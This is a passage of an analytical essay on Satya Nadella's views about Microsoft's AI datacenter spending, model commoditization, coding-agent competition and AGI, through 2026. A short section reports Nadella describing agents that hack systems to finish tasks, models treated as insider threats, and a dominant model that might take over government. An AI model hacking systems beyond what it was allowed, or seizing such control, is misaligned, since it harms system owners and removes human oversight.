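The last reason was profit. Nadella expected much of Microsoft's margin to come from the databases, storage and other services it sells alongside the AI chips. Renting out machines without these services, known as bare-metal hosting, earns less. Dwarkesh Patel asked what would happen if businesses bought everything from AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Azure only supplied the machines. Nadella answered that the labs' models would be available on Azure, where customers could combine several of them with a database to build an application. Some later figures support this. In the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft reported that revenue from one database service, PostgreSQL, rose 55%, and that the number of its customers who also used Foundry, the Azure service that supplies AI models, rose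 80%. But SemiAnalysis had spoken to more than 140 buyers of computing power and found that Azure was not a significant supplier of managed GPU clusters to AI startups. Microsoft had turned down some large contracts without winning much of this smaller business.

Dylan Patel's best reply was that Microsoft could have built the extra three and a half gigawatts and used them for Azure, Microsoft 365 and GitHub Copilot rather than for OpenAI. Nadella said he might want that capacity in other places, and asked whether he should "overbuild" in 2027 or spread the work over 2027 and 2028. This doesn't explain why Microsoft was already renting machines from neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Dylan Patel named recent deals with Iris Energy, Nebius and Lambda. Nadella said he was happy to rent wherever he could see demand, and that customers who reached a neocloud through Azure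 would still buy Azure's storage and databases. SemiAnalysis was harsher, saying Microsoft was now paying other companies' margins because it had stopped building its own data centers.

### What waiting costs

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows the tradeoff Nadella makes by spreading out purchases. Suppose Microsoft has $10 billion to spend and $1 billion buys one unit of computing today. It can buy ten units now, or it can spend $5 billion now and $5 billion in a year, when each dollar buys twice as much computing. Under the second plan, it gets five units now and ten more a year later.

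| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Spend half now, half in a year | 5 | 15 | 15 | 35 |

If customers want only five units in the first year, waiting is clearly better, because the other five would sit idle. In a shortage, customers would take all ten, so waiting means five fewer units in the first year. The second year only just makes up for that, so the plans are level after two years. If customers will pay anything extra for early capacity, buying everything now is better over those two years. Over three years, it is better only if first-year capacity earns more than twice as much per unit as later capacity. That is a large premium, but if a customer signs a five-year contract with Oracle instead, Microsoft loses more than one year of revenue.

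The example also assumes that a shortage won't drive up the price of the new chips. If the price doubles, the second $5 billion buys only five units and waiting gains nothing. And the example leaves out buildings and power, which a company can't count on having on time if it orders them a year ahead.

The shortage also affects how fast chips lose value. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues note that Amazon was still renting out Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017. They estimate that an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, costs only $0.30 to $0.40 an hour to run once the owner has paid for it, so it is worth keeping as long as it rents for more than that. Cloud companies sometimes remove working chips earlier, because newer ones would earn more from the same space and power. A company short of sites therefore has to replace its chips sooner than one with spare room.

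### Research first, then demand

Dwarkesh Patel asked how a hyperscaler should invest if it expects transformative AI in 2040 rather than in three years. Nadella said Microsoft should treat computing for research like any other research expense, and might increase it tenfold every 16 months or two years without waiting for customers. He said demand should determine the rest of the spending, and that Microsoft could build ahead of demand but needed a plan that "doesn't go completely off kilter".

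The rule limits what Microsoft can lose on a mistaken bet about AI progress, but it doesn't settle how far ahead to build, which was the point in dispute. Sites take years to prepare, so following demand means following a forecast of it, and Microsoft's forecasts had been too low. Hood told investors on the October 2025 call, "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not." Nadella was also wary of the AI labs' forecasts. When Dwarkesh Patel brought up their projections of $100 billion in revenue by 2027 or 2028, Nadella replied that a lab raising money has to "put some numbers out there", though he added that OpenAI and Anthropic had performed well so far.

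Hood guards against overbuilding by having Microsoft buy the expensive parts last. On the July 2026 call, she explained that chips have shorter lead times than buildings, so if demand falls, Microsoft can slow its chip purchases and leave the space empty. This makes sense, and it also supports Dylan Patel's argument. If chips are most of the cost and Microsoft can order them late, it could have kept more sites in reserve fairly cheaply.

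### The test of 2026

Microsoft's spending rose throughout the following year, and the shortage continued.

| Quarter ending | Capital spending | Share spent on short-lived assets, mainly chips | Azure revenue growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $34.9 billion | about half | 40% |
| June 2026 | $41 billion | about two thirds | 43% |
| September 2026 | $45.2 billion | about three quarters | 48% |

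The first two rows come from Microsoft's earnings calls. In the third, the spending and growth figures come from Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (2026), and the share comes from 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion a quarter, which fits Hood's strategy of buying chips late. Other spending fell, partly because Microsoft began assuming that its buildings would last 25 years. That made more of its new leases operating leases, which it does not count as capital spending.

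For the same reason, the annual total understates what Microsoft is committing. In July it expected to spend about $175 billion in calendar 2026, a figure it had lowered only to reflect the change in leases. In October Hood put the total at about $170 billion, according to *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). Spending in the September quarter had been below Microsoft's forecast of more than $50 billion, and Hood blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies, a risk of leasing. She still expected Microsoft's free cash flow to remain positive in the fiscal year to June 2027. In the interview, Dylan Patel had said that everyone's free cash flow seemed to be heading to zero, and Meta's did turn negative in 2026, which Microsoft has avoided by being cautious.

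In October 2025 Hood expected Microsoft to be short of capacity until at least June 2026, and in October 2026 she said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft added a gigawatt in the quarter to June 2026 and said it was on track to double its capacity in two years. Its count of 88 new data centers for that fiscal year does not show whether the Wisconsin site opened on schedule. At a gigawatt a quarter, the three and a half gigawatts that Dylan Patel complained about amount to less than a year of construction. Much of that capacity would not have been ready by 2026 anyway, so the pause can explain only part of the shortage.

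How Microsoft rationed its chips is better evidence for his argument. A few days before the interview, Hood told investors that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the security products and GitHub got chips first. Microsoft's researchers and product engineers also had priority, so Azure's customers bore most of the shortage. In July 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, reported that Copilot was still getting chips before Azure customers. Microsoft could have used more capacity itself, as Dylan Patel had said. Hood said Azure's growth could have been higher, but would not estimate the lost revenue.

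Nadella kept, with exceptions, to his policy of refusing demand that was too concentrated in one customer, location or type of hardware. He described the policy on the October 2025 call and said he felt better the day after each refusal. He did not name anyone he had refused, or say that new AI labs as a group could not rent raw machines. Anthropic has since committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, Herrera reports. That is about $7 billion a year, which is modest next to Azure's yearly revenue of more than $100 billion.

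OpenAI is a larger exception. Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than the leading AI labs, which is the balance Nadella wanted. But Microsoft's backlog of signed contracts had grown by 84% to $678 billion, and by only 25% without OpenAI, which implies that OpenAI accounts for at least $217 billion, or nearly a third. Microsoft still depends heavily on OpenAI being able to pay, even though it avoided becoming mainly OpenAI's host.

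Nadella's February 2025 forecast that leasing would get cheaper has done badly so far. On the July 2026 call, Hood pointed to spot-market prices as a sign of scarcity. In June, Google had agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). That comes to roughly $11.50 per chip per hour:

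$920 million ÷ 110,000 chips ÷ 730 hours ≈ $11.50

In November 2025, SemiAnalysis had described three-year contracts for 8,000 GPUs at a little over $500 million, or about $2.40 per GPU-hour. The deals may involve different generations of chip, and Google's price may include other equipment, so the comparison does not measure how much prices rose, but it is still hard to reconcile with a glut.

Microsoft was looking to lease from SpaceX too. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that the companies held talks over the summer of 2026. On 18 November, Nadella said Microsoft would lease from SpaceX if capacity were available, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft CEO Nadella Says SpaceX Lease Depends on Available Capacity* (2026). His forecast was about leases in 2027 and 2028, so it could still come true.

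## Whether Nadella changed his mind about AGI and the value of models

Nadella's rule was to pay for research first and then follow demand, so he could plan for AGI without saying when he expected it. He gave no date in November 2025. Dylan Patel said that many of the podcast's guests thought AI was the final technological revolution, and that Nadella seemed to see it differently. Nadella replied that AI might be the biggest change since the Industrial Revolution, but that these were still "early innings". He was optimistic that the scaling laws, the regular gains in models from more computing power and data, would keep holding. Later, describing MAI's research, he said superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, still needed "the next five, six, seven, eight breakthroughs". Nobody knows how far apart those breakthroughs will come, so his count does not imply a date.

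Nadella gave time estimates only for economic diffusion, the time an economy takes to reorganize itself around a technology. Dwarkesh Patel asked who would profit if, perhaps in five, ten or twenty years, a machine could produce "Satya tokens", work that Microsoft's board would value as highly as Nadella's own. Nadella talked about growth instead. He said that what took 70 years, or maybe 150, in the Industrial Revolution might take 20 or 25 this time, and that with luck 200 years of change could fit into 20.

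That last hope is about as ambitious as the 10% growth he had asked for in February. If output grows by only 1% a year for two centuries, fitting the same growth into 20 years means ten years' growth every year:

1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.105, or about 10.5% a year

He had therefore not lowered his standard for AI. He had put a rough timescale on it, and a long one.

Dwarkesh Patel introduced the phrase "2040 timelines" when he asked how a hyperscaler should invest, after suggesting that Nadella might think Sam Altman would eventually be right. In Dwarkesh Patel's published transcript, Nadella responds by discussing his budget for research computing and neither accepts nor rejects the date.

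The Effective Altruism Forum post's claim that Nadella does not believe in AGI is based mainly on a different answer, in which he doubted that one model would do every job in the economy. That doubt was about the market and is consistent with believing in AGI, since people have general intelligence and still specialize, and several companies could have AGI at once. The post ends with the milder claim that he does not expect AGI soon. He never said this, but his remarks about early innings and missing breakthroughs make it plausible.

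Nadella's view of AI as a tool had hardly changed since February. In November he borrowed a metaphor from the computer scientist Raj Reddy, who said AI should be either a guardian angel or a "cognitive amplifier". Nadella had used the second term in February, when Dwarkesh Patel asked whether an AI could ever sit on Microsoft's board and he described an agent that would keep the human directors on topic. Both times, he was asked about AI replacing human judgment and described AI that assists it.

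### Why models might become a commodity

Dwarkesh Patel asked why the model companies would not take all the profit. He said models that then did two-minute tasks might later work alone for days, and a lab could charge thousands of dollars for what was effectively a coworker. Nadella began his answer with Copilot's "auto" setting, which chooses a model for each request. He said that if several models could do the job, Copilot could choose among them, and then "the commodity there will be models".

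Second, Nadella thought there would always be a fairly capable open-weight model. A company whose scaffolding people use every day collects data on their work. It can train a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters) further on that data and move most of its tasks to the result. The lab that did the original research may therefore suffer a "winner's curse", because its innovation is "one copy away" from becoming a commodity. The term usually refers to the highest bidder in an auction, who has probably overpaid, but Nadella used it for a lab whose work others can copy.

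In February, Nadella had already expected open-weight models to limit closed ones. In November he added that the owner of the scaffolding could become a model maker itself. He admitted that the argument could "be made both ways", and that a model far ahead of all the others would take the whole market.

Dylan Patel objected that profits were moving the other way. He said Anthropic's gross margin on inference, the share of revenue left after the cost of running its models, had risen from well below 40% to more than 60% during 2025. This happened while OpenAI, Google, xAI and a growing number of Chinese open-weight models were competing with it. Even if the starting point was as high as 40%, the change in revenue for each dollar spent on running the models is large:

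1 ÷ (1 − 0.40) ≈ $1.67, and 1 ÷ (1 − 0.60) = $2.50

Anthropic's gross profit per dollar of running costs more than doubled, from $0.67 to $1.50. If models were already a commodity, competition would have forced Anthropic to pass its savings on to customers. But inference margins exclude the cost of research and training, which Nadella thought a lab might not recover. A lab can earn a 60% margin on inference and still lose money overall, so the figures are evidence against commoditization in 2025 but don't disprove the winner's curse.

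Nadella conceded that better models had probably discredited the idea that a company could succeed by simply wrapping a model. He said Microsoft's products went deeper than that, and gave Excel Agent as an example. He also threatened to switch labs if one charged too much, saying "I'll substitute you".

Dwarkesh Patel objected that better models will need less scaffolding, because a model that can use a computer as well as a person can read Excel's formulas without Microsoft's help or move the data to other software. Nadella replied that even a fully autonomous agent needs a computer, an identity, security and somewhere to store its work, and that it will use fewer tokens if it has proper tools. Microsoft could charge per agent as well as per user. He said companies that build such agents were already asking for Windows 365, which rents out PCs in the cloud. He expected the tools business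 to become "an infrastructure business in support of agents doing work".

This explains what Microsoft would sell, but not why it would keep a high margin. Dylan Patel expected labs to train models for migration, such as converting a company's spreadsheets into real databases. An agent that can do that could probably also move the company from Microsoft's storage to Amazon's, which would limit what Microsoft can charge. In Microsoft's favor, he also said that the mainframe business had grown for two decades although nobody talked about it anymore. Nadella expected people and agents to work side by side for a long time. He added that Microsoft would be a model company too, which is a hedge in case the profits do go to models.

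The cost of running models also threatens the way Microsoft charges for software. Dylan Patel pointed out that serving an extra user costs almost nothing for ordinary online software but a significant amount for AI. Nadella said in November that a subscription could entitle customers to a certain amount of use. By June 2026 he was sure that customers would pay both a subscription and a charge for usage, according to 卜's *微软CEO深度访谈*, which reports on Nadella's interview with the newsletter Stratechery. Usage charges protect Microsoft when models are expensive, but they also show customers what the models cost and so give them a reason to want cheaper ones.

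### The market for coding agents

The interviewers used coding to test whether Microsoft could keep its position. They showed Nadella a chart of yearly revenue, estimated from current sales, with Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot at around $1 billion each and OpenAI's Codex at $700–800 million.

| | End of 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole market | about $0.5 billion | $5–6 billion |
| GitHub Copilot | about $0.5 billion | about $1 billion |
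| Copilot's share | nearly all | 17–20% |

Dylan Patel said the later share was under 25%, and it is somewhat lower when calculated from the dollar figures. He was also less certain about the starting share than the table suggests, calling it near 100% or at least "way above 50%".

Nadella said he loved the chart. Copilot was still at the top, and its rivals were all young companies, which he took as a sign that Microsoft was in the right market. He compared this market with the cloud, where Microsoft has a much lower share than it had in the server era but a far larger business. The market's growth partly supports him. When a company's share falls from 100% to 20%, its revenue rises only if the market grows more than fivefold, and this one grew at least tenfold.

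But Copilot gained only about $0.5 billion of the $4.5–5.5 billion in new revenue, or roughly a tenth. If it keeps getting a tenth of new revenue, its share will continue to fall toward 10%. And even if Copilot's revenue doubled, its profit wouldn't grow if its margin halved.

The chart does not settle whether models or scaffolding matter more. Cursor supports Nadella's argument because it became as large as Copilot without being a leading lab. Claude Code and Codex count against it because Anthropic and OpenAI started with the models, built the scaffolding themselves, and together earned more than Copilot did.

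Nadella said Microsoft had no "birthright" to keep winning. He planned to make GitHub the place where all the agents work, with one subscription covering Codex, Claude, Grok and others. The rival agents already stored much of their code there. Dylan Patel replied that GitHub itself might grow by 10–20% a year, which is good for most businesses but small compared with a market that had just grown tenfold.

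### A model that learns every job

Dwarkesh Patel's strongest challenge was about continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from its work after deployment. A person who learns a job can pass on only part of that knowledge, but copies of a model could work in thousands of different jobs and combine everything they learn. As the model improved, more companies would use it, and it would learn from them too. Microsoft could then no longer swap it for another, because no other model would know all those jobs.

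Nadella agreed that it would be "game set match" if a single model was the most widely deployed, saw all the data and learned continually. He did not expect that to happen in every field, country and type of customer at once. He said programmers were using several models, and companies use different databases for different purposes. He also argued that a model company needs other businesses to build on its API, which they won't do if it intends to own every category itself.

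His evidence is too weak to support his conclusion. Programmers in 2025 were using a variety of models, but those models did not learn continually, so this is weak evidence about what would happen once one did. The comparison with databases has a similar flaw, because a database does not get better at one company's work by serving another.

Nadella's argument about governments was better. In February he had said that states would not stand by if AI became very powerful. In November he said they would insist on several models, including an open-weight one, so that a country could move its data if it lost access to the best model. Dwarkesh Patel had suggested chips as a counterexample, since countries that want their own industry still buy from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A government can keep an alternative available, but it cannot easily make it as good, and a country that refuses a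 much better model gives up some growth. Open-source software can also be a limited check. Nadella often cites Linux as the check on Windows, but Dylan Patel noted that Windows is still the main operating system on personal computers, even in China.

### Alignment and monitoring

Neither interviewer asked about alignment in November 2025, although Dwarkesh Patel had pressed Nadella on it in February. Nadella did discuss monitoring as a product. GitHub's new Mission Control would let a customer direct several coding agents, and he expected a large market for tools that record which agent changed which code, and when. Such records would also help with safety. But customers will pay mainly to catch errors that cost them money, and an agent can also harm people who are not customers.

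Nadella talked about safety much more in 2026. *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026) reports that he told the All-In Podcast in September that AI must serve people and stay fully under human control. He supported independent testing. He also said that when an agent hacks a system to complete its task, developers should stop and fix the problem, as they would a database bug that loses data.

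Nadella went further in October on another podcast, 20VC, according to a Business Insider report relayed by IT之家's *微软CEO纳德拉：以前我认为AI越强大也会越安全，现在不信了* (2026). Asked what he had changed his mind about in the past year, he said he used to assume that models would become aligned on their own as they improved. He now thought alignment might be a harder and different kind of problem. Earlier that month he had urged companies to treat AI models as insider threats and to design their defenses as if a model had already been compromised.

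This is his clearest change of mind, and it weakens the comparison with a database bug. An engineer knows what a database should do and can check that a repair works, but a developer who corrects one bad action by an agent is much less sure what the agent will do in a new situation. His old belief also fits poorly with his remark in February 2025 that parts of alignment were unsolved science.

*Satya Nadella at DealBook* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nadella said that without alignment "we are in a world of hurt", and that models whose reasoning people cannot read should be banned. In a December essay, "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence", he welcomed the debate about how to pace AI development. He also praised the White House's AI accord, though Microsoft was not among the six companies that signed it in September (Constantin, 2026, *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence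 essay turns to AI costs*).

### "AGI-pilled"

Nadella also began to sound more alarmed about concentration. In June 2026 he compared the AI transition to the early years of globalization and warned that AI dominance could "hollow out entire industries" (Moore, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*). Later that month he said AI should benefit more than a few firms "eating up the economy" (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft CEO warns AI's future can't be monopolized*).

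In November he told reporters at Microsoft's Ignite conference that he was "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will matter. He immediately qualified the phrase, saying he meant it "at an economy level", as a question about how politics and the economy would organize around AGI. He did not say that AGI had arrived or predict when it would. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) reprints much of The Verge's report of his remarks.

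He then asked what would become of companies if intelligence has network effects and "the model sees anything and learns it". Dwarkesh Patel had put a very similar argument to him a year earlier, and Nadella had discussed it then as a reason for Microsoft not to bet on one model. Now he said a single dominant model could become a health care company or a bank, or even take over the government. He also returned to the worry about labor he had raised in February, saying that nobody could win a democratic election in an economy with only capital.

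His forecast had changed less than his tone. In a podcast released the same week, on 16 November, he still said that the world would not converge on one all-knowing model, according to 虎嗅网's *微软CEO 纳德拉深度访谈* (2026). He thought there should be as many customized model systems as companies. The two positions are consistent if he thinks a single winner is unlikely but would be disastrous. They also suit Microsoft, which sells access to many models. The reporters at Ignite had been asking him about Anthropic's new office products, which compete with Microsoft's and are evidence that a lab can move from models into applications.

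None of this meets the test he set in February 2025. He discussed GDP again on CNN in July 2026, but the IMF's October forecast for world growth was still far below 10%. He estimated that diffusion would take 20 to 25 years, so one year of ordinary growth proves little either way, and the growth test will be hard to fail for a long time.

### How companies could keep the value

In 2026 Nadella turned the argument about data and scaffolding into advice for Microsoft's customers. 许 describes a talk he gave at Stanford in *微软CEO纳德拉：AI时代护城河不在模型，而在公司独有的学习回路*. Nadella warned there that a company that only consumes general models may be unable to sustain its value. He said each company should build a "hill-climbing machine". The company writes private tests based on its own work and sets up an environment where a model can practice those tasks. It scores the results, trains the model on them, and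 repeats. Microsoft 365 could track how employees handle a process, such as bringing in a new hire, and draft the first tests from that. The company would own the data and the trained result.

If companies did this, no single model would have access to all the data, and one of the conditions for "game set match" would fail. It is less clear that they will do it. A company that shares its data may get a better or cheaper model right away, while everyone shares the risk of concentration. The system would also leave customers dependent on Microsoft, which runs it. 林 reports that Nadella suggested on the All-In Podcast that a company could test for lock-in by replacing the underlying model and seeing whether its results collapse. A careful customer would also test what happens when it replaces Microsoft's platform.

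The podcast's hosts also asked him whether collapsing API prices had put the leading labs in crisis. He said pressure from open-weight models was real and welcome, because companies that build applications can't survive if the model makers take all the profit. Falling prices fit his commodity argument, but margins may not have fallen, since the cost of running models may have dropped just as fast. At DealBook, he said Microsoft can trail the frontier with far less computing power. That strategy relies on the same "one copy away" reasoning, and on somebody else continuing to pay for frontier models. If the winner's curse were severe, the labs would cut back and Microsoft would have less to follow.

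In his December essay, Nadella wrote that AI is already capable enough for much everyday office work, and that companies buying AI should ask "how much intelligence the task is worth". Microsoft uses small programs that decide in milliseconds whether a request needs a large model. Nadella drew on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that each further search for information brings a smaller return.

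A made-up example shows what this could do to a lab. Suppose a company has 100 tasks, and a leading model costs $20 a task while a small one costs $1. Sending everything to the leading model costs $2,000. If the company sends it only the ten hardest tasks, the bill is:

10 × $20 + 90 × $1 = $290

The lab loses 90% of its revenue from this customer, as Nadella's argument implies, but still receives $200 of the $290 the customer spends on models, or 69%. The leading lab can therefore keep most of the revenue even when cheap models do most of the work. Whether it ends up worse off depends on how many more hard tasks companies find once the easy ones are cheap.
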